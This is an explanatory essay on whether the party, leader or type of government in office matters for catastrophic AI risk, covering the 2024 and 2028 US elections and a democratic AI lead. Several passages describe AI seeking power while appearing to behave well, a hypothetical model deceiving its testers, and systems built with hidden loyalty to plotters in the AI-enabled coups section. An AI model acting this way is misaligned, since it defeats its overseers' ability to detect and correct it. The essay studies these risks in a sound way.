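# Whether it matters for catastrophic risk who governs while transformative AI is developed

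## What the question asks and why it is asked now

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, however the technology works and whether the change comes from one system or thousands. The related term artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by ability rather than effect, and means a system that matches people at most intellectual work. Barnett and Scher (2025), researchers at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that AI which outdoes people at most cognitive tasks would already be an event on the scale of the industrial revolution. They expect the worst dangers somewhat later, as the systems far surpass human ability.

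Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a global scale, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) defines the worst class of outcome, existential catastrophe, as a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover, and includes permanent dystopia as well as extinction. A dictatorship that nobody could ever remove might therefore be existential even if it killed far fewer people than a pandemic with fifty million deaths, which would be a catastrophe but not an existential one.

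Governments fund, regulate, buy from and sometimes take over industries, so some people ask whether the chance of an AI catastrophe depends on who holds office while companies develop transformative AI. Most of the argument concerns the United States, because most frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, are based there.

### Four routes to catastrophe

Barnett and Scher sort the dangers by outcome: people lose control of AI, someone misuses it, great powers go to war, or a harmful regime becomes permanent. Hendrycks and colleagues sort them by cause, so their list includes competitive races and organisational accidents, either of which could lead to several of the same outcomes.

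**Loss of control** means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a system might pursue a badly chosen target to an extreme, drift from its original goals as its surroundings change, or seek power because power helps with almost any goal. It might do any of this while appearing to behave well. Barnett and Scher, who are at the pessimistic end of the field, expect loss of control by default if anyone soon builds AI far beyond human ability. A government could set up the legal and technical means to monitor the specialised chips that AI training needs and to halt a dangerous project.

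**Misuse** covers malicious people who use AI to cause mass harm, above all with biological or chemical weapons. In 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway with a chemical agent and killed 13 people. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI would give the next such group the expertise to do much worse. They cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers rewarded a drug-design system for toxicity, and it generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons within six hours. Producing an actual weapon from one of these candidates would still take much more work. A government could restrict access to the most dangerous models and make developers pay for the damage their systems do.

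**Seizure of power by a few people** could happen if a leader, faction or company used AI to gain control that nobody else could undo. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order, and sufficiently capable AI could replace many of them. Hendrycks and colleagues add that censorship and mass surveillance could make such rule irreversible. This is usually called lock-in, meaning that a state of affairs, such as one group's rule, becomes nearly impossible to reverse. A government could split authority over the most capable systems among several institutions, so that no single office or firm controls them. But the government may itself be the group that seizes power, which makes it harder to rely on the state for protection.

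**War between great powers** might follow if one country feared that a rival's AI was about to give it a decisive military advantage. It might also start by accident, if automated weapons escalated a clash faster than commanders could intervene. A government could negotiate limits with its rivals and ways for each side to verify the other's compliance. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when Vasili Arkhipov talked a Soviet submarine captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo after the captain and the political officer had both consented. The story suggests that it can matter a great deal who takes part in a decision, but it is only indirect evidence about who governs, because Arkhipov was neither elected nor a political officeholder.

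A single government decision might make one of the four catastrophes less likely and another more likely. Barnett and Scher rate several policies against each risk. They judge that a US national project, in which Washington races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide, would carry a low risk of misuse but a high risk of loss of control, war and harmful lock-in. They rate light regulation of private companies as high risk for loss of control and misuse, and middling for war and lock-in. Even the international halt they favour gets a middling rating for lock-in. These ratings are the judgements of two analysts who openly advocate a halt, not measurements, but the general point does not depend on accepting them.

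### Size, sign and action

The effect of political control is the difference in the chance of catastrophe between one government holding office and its realistic alternative. In symbols, with C for catastrophe and A and B for the two governments, it is

P(C | A) − P(C | B).

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 10% under A and 9% under B. The effect is then one percentage point in B's favour. The comparison is between realistic alternatives because almost any government looks dangerous beside an ideal one, which is rarely an available choice.

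People who argue about this often treat three questions as one. The first is whether political control changes the risk, and by how much. The second is which government would be safer. The third is whether the answer should guide anyone's vote, donations or career.

A person can easily be confident that who governs has a large effect on catastrophic risk without knowing which party would reduce it. If party A would be better at preventing misuse and party B better at avoiding war, the safer choice depends on which of the two disasters is more likely, and people who have studied the subject for years disagree about that. Philosophers call the extreme case cluelessness, in which a person cannot say whether an act's long-run effects are good or bad on balance.

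Knowing how much the choice of government affects catastrophic risk, and in which direction, does not settle whether to act. A donor may consistently believe that the effect is large and that one candidate is safer, yet decide not to act because she thinks her money would do more good in a research laboratory, or that a campaign about AI risk would make the subject partisan and leave everyone worse off. Someone else may think the effect is tiny and act anyway, because she believes that even a tiny change in the chance of extinction is worth a lot.

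Separating the size of the effect from its sign avoids a lot of pointless argument. "The companies will decide this, whoever is president" is a claim about size. Evidence that presidents have great power over companies would count against that claim, but it would not refute "Nobody can tell which party is safer", which is a claim about sign.

### A leader, a party or a type of government

"Who governs" has three meanings in this debate. It can mean a particular leader, with that person's judgement, temperament and choice of advisers. It can mean a party, which brings its own appointees, donors and voters and usually outlasts any leader. Or it can mean a type of government, such as a democracy in which courts and a legislature can check the executive, or an autocracy in which they cannot.

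Each meaning calls for a different comparison. To study the effect of a leader, one might compare Donald Trump with another Republican who could have had the job. For a party, the comparison is between a Republican administration and a Democratic one. For a type of government, it is often between countries, such as the United States and China. Evidence about one comparison may be worthless for another. Proof that democracies handle dangerous technology better than dictatorships would not help a voter choose between two candidates who would both leave the country's institutions unchanged. The same proof would help if one of the candidates were likely to weaken those institutions, which is one reason people confuse the meanings.

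### Who holds office, and under what rules

As of December 2026, the president of the United States is Donald Trump, a Republican. Under the Twentieth Amendment, his term ends at noon on 20 January 2029, and the Congress elected in November 2026 takes over on 3 January 2027 (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*). Democrats will control both chambers of that Congress. They won the Senate on election night (PBS News, *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races*, 2026). Stevenson (2026), in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, counts 56 of 100 senators for the Democrats, including two independents who sit with them, and cites an NBC News estimate of 259 of 435 House members.

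In a parliamentary country a majority like that would form the government, but in the United States the president runs the executive branch and holds office for a fixed term whether or not Congress supports him.

He can also block laws. When both chambers pass a bill, the president can sign it, let it become law without his signature after ten days, or veto it by returning it with his objections. A vetoed bill becomes law only if two-thirds of each chamber then vote for it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Regular Vetoes and Pocket Vetoes* explains. If every member votes, that takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Stevenson calculates that the Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House.

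Most bills face another obstacle before they reach the president. Senators can prolong debate to prevent a vote, a tactic known as the filibuster, and it takes 60 of the 100 senators to end the debate. The U.S. Senate's *About Filibusters and Cloture* traces the tactic back to the first session of 1789. A minority no longer has to keep talking to block a bill; it can vote against ending the debate. Democrats are four votes short of 60. They could change the rule by a simple majority, but Greene (2026), in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*, finds them divided over whether to try. Independent Voter News pointed out in *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) that a change might have no practical effect until 2029, because Trump could veto whatever they passed. Certain tax and spending measures can avoid the filibuster through a procedure called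 budget reconciliation, but the president can still veto them.

The new majority will hold some powers outright. The Senate confirms or rejects the president's nominees for senior posts and judgeships, and since the 2010s a simple majority has been enough to end debate on them. Committee chairs in both chambers can hold hearings, demand documents and issue subpoenas without the president's approval. Adrienne Ramsay, a former congressional and federal budget official whom Stevenson interviewed, described the position as a strong defensive hand and "a modest offensive one". *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) reaches much the same conclusion about AI policy, that oversight may increase but the president will keep the veto.

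The president can act without Congress through executive orders, which are written directives, typically to federal officials. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders* that an order has legal force only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on powers that Congress has delegated to him, and that courts can review whether it does. Within those limits, an order can have large effects. One led to the internment of Japanese Americans in the Second World War, and another barred racial discrimination in the armed forces. But the next president can generally revoke an order with a signature. Congress can also cancel an order that relies on delegated power, but only by passing a law, which the president can veto.

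### AI in late 2026

The question is urgent if transformative AI could arrive soon. Some leading developers say that AI able to improve itself is near, because AI that speeds up AI research helps to build a better successor, which speeds up the research again (ABC News, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, 2026). They have some evidence. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026), and its safety document describes the model as the first it has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement (quoted in thezvi, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*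 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, also finds rapid gains and adds that they are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays press coverage of METR's results, says that the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Yet the same systems do badly where success is hard to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to match a training technique that human researchers had invented, and the best attempt achieved 15% of the human gain. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2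 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from her own organisation, the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard it sets for an employee. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that the popular forecasts badly overstate what AI can do at work, and that the gap is widening.

If the developers are right about the pace, the decisive systems could arrive while Trump is president and a Democratic Congress can obstruct him. They may well arrive under a president who has not yet been elected if Naam is right instead.

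## The view that the party or leader in power could be decisive

If AI developers are roughly right about the pace of progress, a single president could make most of the government's important decisions about transformative AI. People who think the party or leader in power could be decisive base their case on this possibility. Many of them would accept that presidents usually matter less than voters imagine, but they think AI could be an exception because one president might make a few decisions in a short time that are very hard to reverse.

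### One term, one decision-maker

People made this argument for both candidates before the 2024 presidential election, in which Trump defeated Kamala Harris. At the time, Sam Altman of OpenAI was talking about transformative AI in four or five years, Dario Amodei of Anthropic was talking about human-level AI in two, and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. On any of these forecasts, the critical period could easily begin within the next four-year term. *2028 should not be AI safety's first foray into politics* (2025) states the idea about as strongly as anyone has, saying that either the 2024 or the 2028 election is "probably the most important election in human history".

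A president could affect the risk of catastrophe even if AGI arrived after he left office. His successor would inherit any laws, safety research and international agreements from his term. If there were none, the successor would have to start from nothing, with less time.

Suppose engineers at a frontier developer warn the White House that their newest model has deceived its testers. The company's chief executive thinks they are exaggerating, and intelligence officials report that a Chinese developer is three months behind. The president has to decide whom to believe, whether to stop the model, whether to seek a deal with Beijing, and whether the government should start using the system itself. He may have only days, and nobody will have written a law or party programme for this situation.

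The average position of a president's party usually predicts his decisions fairly well. One participant in the 2024 debate agreed but argued that this fails in a crisis, when the leader's own character and competence matter most. If advanced AI brings more crises, then a president's temperament and choice of appointees are better guides to his decisions than the party's platform. Appointees decide which warnings reach the president and how seriously to present them, and they will soon report less bad news if he fires people for reporting it.

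There was also a practical reason to look at character. *AI Risk and the US Presidential Candidates* (2024) compared the candidates shortly before the first primaries, starting from the premise that artificial superintelligence will by default cause human extinction. But it acknowledged that the candidates had hardly mentioned AI. Anyone comparing them therefore had to rely on indirect evidence.

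The argument depends on AGI arriving soon. If it takes fifteen years, several presidents will share the decisions and no single election is likely to be decisive. The argument also assumes that the government learns of the danger while it can still act. If both conditions hold, there is good reason to think that who holds power could have a large effect, but not yet to prefer one party. To justify a preference, people also had to say which qualities would help and who had them.

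### The 2024 case for Harris

A few weeks before the election, volunteers, many from AI safety circles, tried to do this in a post on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk has long been discussed. Several had dropped other work to campaign against Trump, and some withheld their names because they feared the consequences of being publicly partisan. They warned readers that they had tried to be objective but had surely fallen well short.

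They compared the candidates on a dozen qualities they would want in whoever is in power when dangerous AI arrives. The table shows the nine for which they gave reasons. Operation Warp Speed, which appears twice, was the partnership between Trump's first administration and private companies that produced Covid-19 vaccines in under a year.

| Quality | Advantage | Main evidence the volunteers gave |
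|---|---|---|
| Appreciates the risks from AI | Unclear | Harris had acknowledged a possible threat to humanity's existence but stressed present harms. Trump had voiced some worries, and his backers disagreed among themselves. |
| Listens to advisers worried about AI | Harris, moderate | The Biden administration had fairly good relations with AI safety researchers. Trump had Elon Musk on one side and the investor Marc Andreessen, a critic of AI safety, on the other. |
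| General competence | Harris, moderate | Harris could draw on more talent, though her staff turnover was high. Trump's most competent officials had often left. |
| Caution | Harris, moderate | Trump reportedly ordered the killing of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani with almost no deliberation. Harris's attitude to risk was hard to judge. |
| Acts outside conventional limits | Trump, moderate | The Soleimani strike, Operation Warp Speed, and the attempt to overturn the 2020 election. |
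| Can tell good arguments from bad | Harris, strong | Several of Trump's former advisers had a very low opinion of his reasoning. |
| Respects democratic norms | Harris, strong | Trump had tried to overturn the 2020 election and promised retribution against opponents. |
| Unlikely to use AI for personal power | Harris, strong | Former officials described Trump as preoccupied with power. Harris seemed about as ambitious as other career politicians. |
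| Executes projects | Trump, moderate | Operation Warp Speed and less red tape for drug makers. Harris did not appear to have led a major project. |

They gave Harris a weak advantage on two of the remaining three qualities, adapting to new circumstances and negotiating internationally, and Trump a weak advantage on the third, sparing companies needless burdens. They expected readers to disagree about whether the third was good.

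Harris leads on eight of the twelve and Trump on three, but the volunteers did not add up the scores. They thought that Trump's drive for power, disregard for democratic institutions and lack of competence were enough to rule him out, whatever his other strengths. The emphasis on power makes sense if AI could let a leader act without other people's cooperation. The volunteers also guessed that the chance of catastrophe would differ by five percentage points between the two candidates if AGI arrived by 2032, though they called their numbers made up.

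There was plenty of evidence about Trump, much of it from people who had worked closely with him. Some of them had also fallen out with him, which is a reason for caution, but the fact that many former colleagues said similar things makes their accounts somewhat more credible. The volunteers had very little evidence about Harris. They repeatedly admitted that they knew little about how she would make decisions, and assumed that she would resemble Biden or an ordinary politician. That may have been the best available guess, but it meant comparing Trump's observed behaviour over four years as president with an estimate of hers.

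A second problem is that the qualities overlap. The Soleimani strike counts against Trump under caution and in his favour under willingness to break with convention. The attempt to overturn the election is likewise a grave fault in one row and a sign of useful boldness in another. Whether such acts count for or against a leader depends on what one expects an AI crisis to require, which cannot be determined from a list of qualities.

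Readers raised several objections to the post. One reader doubted that Trump's attitude to democracy had much to do with AI, except that he might stay in power and keep making bad decisions. The post's lead author replied that Trump might be in charge of deploying AGI and negotiating with other nations about it, so his values mattered a great deal, and that contempt for democratic rules was evidence about those values. He also thought, with less confidence, that a leader with democratic instincts might regulate AI better, since the public seemed to want regulation.

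Another reader asked how much a Harris victory would achieve if AI companies could lobby Democrats into killing safety laws. That had just happened in California, where the Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047. This seems to me a better objection than the first, because it could hold even if Harris was the safer candidate. A president who listens to worried advisers but then gives way to the industry might not reduce the risk by much.

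A third objection concerned Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. The volunteers feared that Trump's apparent reluctance to defend the island would encourage China to invade. The reader agreed that the US should protect friendly countries, but pointed out that an invasion might destroy the chip factories and slow down AI. Hardly anyone would want to reduce risk that way, but the same trait in a leader could raise the risk of war and lower the risk of losing control of AI.

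### The 2024 case for Trump

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, agreed with the volunteers about the stakes but came to the opposite conclusion about whom to elect. He thought there was a real chance that the next president would preside over the most significant technological turning point in human history, and that the response to it could easily overshadow every other issue in the election.

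Hammond was writing for effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, though he doesn't quite consider himself one. He asked them to imagine casting the deciding vote and to compare only the consequences. He suggested that educated Americans found Trump repugnant for reasons of culture and status that had little bearing on how a Trump administration would affect the world. He thought personal character should enter the comparison "only indirectly, if at all". Much of his essay therefore concerned growth and innovation, including his claim that Harris's plans to control drug prices would cost lives by discouraging research.

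His argument about AI was about parties and drew on *Asymmetric Politics*, a book by the political scientists Matt Grossmann and David Hopkins, who describe the Democrats as a coalition of social groups and the Republicans as the vehicle of an ideological movement. They argue that Democratic leaders offer specific policies to specific groups, while Republican leaders win support by their loyalty to broad principles.

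Hammond argued that the risks from AGI are still mostly theoretical, so they have few organised victims to demand action. He expected a party that responds to its member groups to tend to turn AI policy towards those groups' existing concerns, such as discrimination by algorithms. The groups would also defend their own positions against the large reforms that AI may require. "Would you entrust the future of humanity to Randi Weingarten?" he asked, naming the president of a teachers' union. He thought a party led by ideas can act sooner, provided somebody can express the problem in terms of its principles.

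The first half of this claim had some support. In a speech in London in November 2023, Harris described an elderly man who lost his health care because of a faulty algorithm, and asked whether that was not "existential for him". The speech is consistent with two readings. One reader of Hammond's essay took the remark as evidence that she did not take the risk of extinction seriously. Another thought she might take it seriously but find it easier to build support for regulation around harms that people already recognised.

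The second half rests mainly on Operation Warp Speed. Hammond traced the programme to White House economists, who published a report on vaccines for pandemic influenza in September 2019, before Covid-19. They concluded that producing vaccines faster would prevent more infections than making them more effective, and recommended large-scale manufacturing and partnerships with private firms. Trump signed an executive order on influenza vaccines the same month, which created the framework that Warp Speed later used. By Hammond's account, no lobby had asked for this, and the idea came from libertarian economists the administration had appointed. He cited an estimate that the programme directly saved 140,000 American lives by making vaccines available sooner.

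This is a good example of a government preparing for a danger that had not yet arrived, and even the volunteers campaigning for Harris gave Trump credit for the programme. But it supports a narrower conclusion than the one Hammond wanted. Libertarian economists already favour faster approval and a larger role for private firms, so the pandemic required policies they supported anyway. An AI crisis might require the government to slow an industry down or shut part of it, and the same principles could then be an obstacle. The programme also depended at least as much on appointees as on party. A few economists in the right jobs, and a request from the National Security Council's biodefence staff, seem to have made much of the difference, and a Democratic administration could also appoint such economists.

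Hammond thought Republicans had reasons of their own to worry about AI: libertarians feared government surveillance, populists feared for what it means to be human, evangelical Christians had religious objections, and many on the right already disliked the big technology companies. He had served on the AI policy committee of Project 2025, a conservative plan for the next administration, and reported that its members took AGI and its risks seriously. *The EA case for Trump*, a short LessWrong post that recommended his essay, called this good news, since Trump had a decent chance of winning and it would help if he cared about keeping AI under human control. The post qualified this by adding "Or, at least, Sam hopes he will be".

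Finally, Hammond turned to China, arguing that if the first country to build AGI has even a modest chance of gaining a decisive economic and military advantage, that country must be the United States. Trump had called very powerful AI alarming, though less alarming than China building it first. Hammond pointed to a leaked draft order from a group close to Trump, which proposed more energy, large AI defence projects, and industry-led efforts to secure advanced systems against foreign adversaries.

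In the most relevant reply, a commenter criticised the race itself, comparing it to hurrying to build doomsday machines because the bad guys will build them, a line of reasoning with a poor record. He added that even someone who accepted that the US was in a race should ask whether loud announcements and faster development were a good way to win it. He thought better security for the leading models and a more cooperative tone towards China might work better. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Hammond for The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Under Trump?* (2024), wanted a president who saw AI as something both countries could gain from and who would provide stable leadership at pivotal moments. He said he would vote for Harris, with some reservations.

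Another reader, Wieman, complained that Hammond had made the case for a generic Republican. Wieman found parts of that case rather good, but argued that Trump led the faction that wanted to abandon most of the policies Hammond was praising, and that Trump had damaged the institutions on which Hammond thought long-term survival depended. A related reply was that many conservatives had joined Trump's first administration hoping to influence him, and that he had sooner or later dismissed them. Their experience makes a policy committee's beliefs weaker evidence of what a president will do.

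*Three Months In, Evaluating Three Rationalist Cases for Trump* looked back in 2025 at Hammond's essay and two others, and drew much the same lesson. All three had paid too much attention to the party's historical tendencies and too little to Trump as an individual. This confuses a leader with his party, since a claim about how Republicans usually govern may be correct and still be a poor guide to how Trump will. Hammond conceded that the results so far had mostly been bad draws, and said his official position was "too soon to tell".

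### A candidate from either party

Both of the 2024 arguments took the two candidates as given. Seth Herd (2026), in *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, proposes starting earlier, with the primaries. He advises people who ask what they can do about AI to help elect a president who shares their concerns, regardless of party.

Herd reasons that Americans already dislike AI, before many of them have clearly lost jobs to it, and that they will like it less as its effects grow. Candidates will notice, so a cautious attitude to AI is likely to feature in the next presidential campaign. McGuire goes further in *The Coming AI Backlash* and expects AI policy to be the campaign's most important issue. Herd thinks a winner who is sincerely concerned, or just thoughtful, could easily slow development and force companies to take safety measures. Forecasts he considers careful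 put much of the chance of AGI's arrival in that president's term, from 2029 to 2033.

But if caution is popular, both nominees will claim to favor it in the general election, and voters will struggle to tell who means it. Herd concludes that the real choice happens in the primaries. Neither party has an incumbent running in 2028, which leaves until the end of 2027 to find candidates who care about the problem or to persuade people who are likely to run anyway.

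Herd answers the objection that the president won't act by pointing to Covid. In January 2020 the government seemed to be ignoring the virus, but within weeks public opinion had swung towards something like panic. He argues that people are bad at extrapolating trends but respond once a danger is obvious, and that a large part of the national security establishment exists to spot dangers before then. He infers little from the government's inaction so far, because he thinks AI has posed almost no danger yet. When people claimed that Anthropic's Mythos model had alarming abilities in computer security, the government reacted, in his words, "immediately and strongly, if capriciously".

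That is a reasonable answer to someone who expects governments not to act, but it creates a difficulty for Herd. If any government will act once the danger is plain, electing a concerned president has less effect on whether the government acts. Electing one could still affect how early and how well it acts, since an administration that already understood the problem might respond less capriciously.

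Herd argues that the president can act, because the executive branch has many legal ways to pressure companies without new laws from Congress. It has usually moved first in emergencies because the other branches are slow. If private companies were producing a new superweapon, he argues, everyone would think it natural for the government to take charge of their security and their customers, and he expects officials to see AGI the same way. Even a limited slowdown, or a temporary ban on AI that can take over whole jobs, might reduce the worst dangers of racing. He has less faith in ordinary regulation, which he finds slow and clumsy, and he admits that all of this may come too late.

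He also denies that slowing down means losing to China. He thinks both sides could plausibly negotiate a slowdown, and he reads Xi Jinping's recent calls to keep AI under human control as a sign of real concern. He accepts that a government that takes charge of AI might concentrate power dangerously, but he doubts that the government will overlook AI's potential, so he treats that danger as another reason to choose someone trustworthy.

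Commenters asked Herd to name a viable candidate who worries about extinction and would not accelerate an arms race. One of them went through the field and found that wanting to slow AI did not always go with taking it seriously. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman, had proposed halting the construction of data centres and banning exports of AI chips, about as drastic a policy as any serious contender has offered, yet she dismissed the technology as a bubble. JD Vance, the Republican vice president, believed that AI would be enormously important and wanted to speed it up. Herd was fairly relaxed about both. He thought that rules meant to protect jobs would probably also slow progress towards dangerous systems, and that Vance had publicly changed his mind on important questions before.

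The same commenter thought that the next president would very probably come from a known group of ten to twenty contenders, so an unknown candidate with the right views would have little chance. Herd agreed that it made more sense to persuade the contenders. He suggested that candidates who say they are worried about AI will tend to become worried, and will hire advisers who already are. This is plausible, but it conflicts with his case for the primaries, because if professing concern tends to produce it, general election speeches matter more than he allows.

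Two other commenters disagreed about whether a president would respond to the danger. One said that AI differs from most causes because it would endanger the president's own family, so a president who came to believe in the danger would act on it however much the companies spent on lobbying. The other replied that every successful politician has met many groups who each believe their issue threatens everything, and has learned to tune them out to some degree. The exchange does not settle what would make a president believe in the danger. Herd hopes that people will be persuaded once they have dealt with a system as capable as themselves, but this is a guess.

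### Which traits matter, and whether unpredictability helps

All three cases assume that a critical period could fall within one term and that a president who wanted to act could do a great deal. They differ on what matters most for safety. The volunteers for Harris put character first, Hammond put the party and its ideas first, and Herd wants a leader who is concerned about AI and has a minimum of decency. Herd thinks a sadist controlling the whole future is the most likely route to something worse than extinction, and he calls the absence of such traits his most important criterion.

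The disagreement about unpredictable leaders runs deeper, because it depends on how well things would go without one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that avoiding catastrophe may require some drastic step that no ordinary politician would want to take. A conventional president takes it one time in ten, and an unpredictable president three times in ten. If the situation requires no such step, the conventional president does no harm, while the unpredictable one causes a catastrophe two times in ten. Let q be the probability that the drastic step is necessary. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then

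conventional: 0.1q + (1 − q)

unpredictable: 0.3q + 0.8(1 − q).

The unpredictable president is the better choice only if q is greater than one half. Someone who expects disaster by default should therefore be more willing to gamble than someone who thinks a competent government would probably avoid it. The volunteers recognized this, describing Trump as the higher-variance choice and conceding that he might be the better fit if survival came to depend on quick, unusual and risky action.

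The threshold changes with the numbers, which depend on judgement. A leader who ignores convention is useful only if he breaks with it at the right moments. One of Trump's defenders praised him for thinking for himself and defying his own party and donors. The reply was that independence is worth having only if it leads to truer beliefs. The defender also held that Trump sincerely believed he had won in 2020. Unless that belief was correct, Trump's independence had not led him to the truth on a very important question, and the defender needed other cases in which it had served Trump better than expert advice.

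An unpredictable president would make it harder to reach an agreement with rival powers to slow down AI. China would have to give up part of its own programme in exchange for American promises, and it would have little reason to do so if it expected the president to change his mind. The same defender thought that foreign leaders were less likely to provoke a president whose reaction they could not foresee, and some deterrence may well work like that.

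## The view that the type of government matters more than the party

Other people think the choice between Republicans and Democrats matters less than whether democracies or autocracies control the most capable AI. On this view, either American party would be tolerable as long as the United States stays ahead of China and remains a democracy, and elections matter mainly because they affect those two conditions.

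### The case for a democratic lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument famous in 2024 with a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He expected that AI far more capable than humans would give whoever built it first a decisive military advantage, so he wanted the United States and its allies to get there first. He also thought it could make a dictatorship permanent for the first time, because a ruler whose robot soldiers and police always obeyed him would no longer need to fear a coup or an uprising.

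Past dictators fell when enough of their informers, officials and soldiers refused orders or changed sides at the same time. AI surveillance and automated weapons could replace the informers and soldiers. If AI also did most of the work in the economy, the ruler would not need a productive population to tax.

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the same danger. He warns that an automated drone army might carry out unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to refuse. He also thinks AI could infer the most private details of every citizen's life from information already widely available. He expects a lead in AI to give a country an overwhelming advantage over other countries, and compares a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

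Amodei therefore wants democracies to form a coalition. Its members would share chips and chip-making equipment, deny both to adversaries, defend one another, and reject AI-powered repression at home. Other countries could join if they met its standards, and ideally all eventually would. Corr (2025), in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, describes an earlier and more ambitious version. Democracies would offer autocracies the benefits of AI in return for non-aggression, then use AI to defeat their censorship, in the hope that the Chinese people would bring about democratic reforms themselves. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* centres the strategy on the democracies' lead in computing power and concludes that the main task is to avoid squandering it.

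By September 2026 Amodei had changed his mind about the speed of AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he still insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and supports restrictions on chip exports and stronger protection against the theft of models.

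Amodei has a commercial interest in this argument. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. That is a good reason to check Amodei's argument, but not to think it false. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) also reported that he includes his own industry in his list of dangers, ranking AI companies just after authoritarian governments.

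The weakest step in the argument is from a lead in AI to domination. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks which capabilities the lead is in, how large it is and how long it will last. He also asks why better models should matter so much more than factories, energy, minerals and alliances. China already generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. Aschenbrenner and Amodei would answer that sufficiently advanced AI will make up for the other weaknesses. They may be right, but a few months' advantage in models would then have to turn into military power before the rival caught up.

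The claim that AI could make a dictatorship permanent is also uncertain. A regime that no longer needed loyal soldiers would avoid one common cause of collapse, but foreign enemies, quarrels among its rulers or faults in the AI itself could still bring it down.

### The same danger inside a democracy

An elected president also depends on people who may refuse his orders. If he orders soldiers to close the legislature, the constitution's ban on doing so helps only if the soldiers take it seriously. AI that replaced them could remove this protection as easily in the United States as in China.

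*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways a small group might take over even an established democracy. A head of government or military commander might replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to him. The leaders of an AI project might build systems that are secretly loyal to them, and this loyalty would stay hidden when the armed forces or other agencies began to use the systems. Or a few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use the systems' superior planning, persuasion and weapons research to gain power until nobody could stop them.

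The first route requires high office, but the second could succeed whoever won the election, because the plotters might work for a company. Preventing the second would take more than choosing a trustworthy president. The government would also have to supervise the developers, and the developers would have to accept checks on their own leaders.

The three researchers recommend that developers forbid the use of their systems in coups, enforce the ban, and have outsiders check the systems for hidden loyalties. They also want several parties to have access to the most capable models, so that no small group has sole access to them. They say governments should set rules for their own use of AI, oversee the developers, and buy the AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

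Amodei proposes some similar protections. He would ban the use of fully autonomous weapons against Americans at home and require such weapons everywhere to respond to courts and legislation. He would also stop the government from buying private data in bulk for surveillance, and give anyone facing government action access to AI as capable as the government's. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* summarises the principle he set out in January 2026, that democracies should use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. It also reports that Anthropic's models run on classified networks through partners such as Palantir, whose software immigration officers use to track down migrants. The Decoder did not think this broke Amodei's rules, but warned that his products could still strengthen autocracy at home.

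*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay whose author has ties to OpenAI and Harvard, argues that relying on well-behaved AI to refuse to take part in a coup is bound to fail. A soldier can go home, read the news and realise what he is part of, but an AI in a classified facility sees only what its users show it. Armed forces will also want systems that follow predictable rules. The author also thinks it would be undemocratic for companies to build AI that decides for itself when to defy a government. He would rather give legislatures, courts, journalists and ordinary citizens strong AI of their own, since an AI monitor can read a huge number of documents and then have its memory erased to protect secrets.

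This is a sensible warning against relying on the AI's character alone, but a less persuasive reason to neglect refusals, because the same essay acknowledges that courts and legislatures have adapted to AI more slowly than the executive. If a president acted within days, an AI that refused an obviously unlawful order might give courts and legislatures time to respond.

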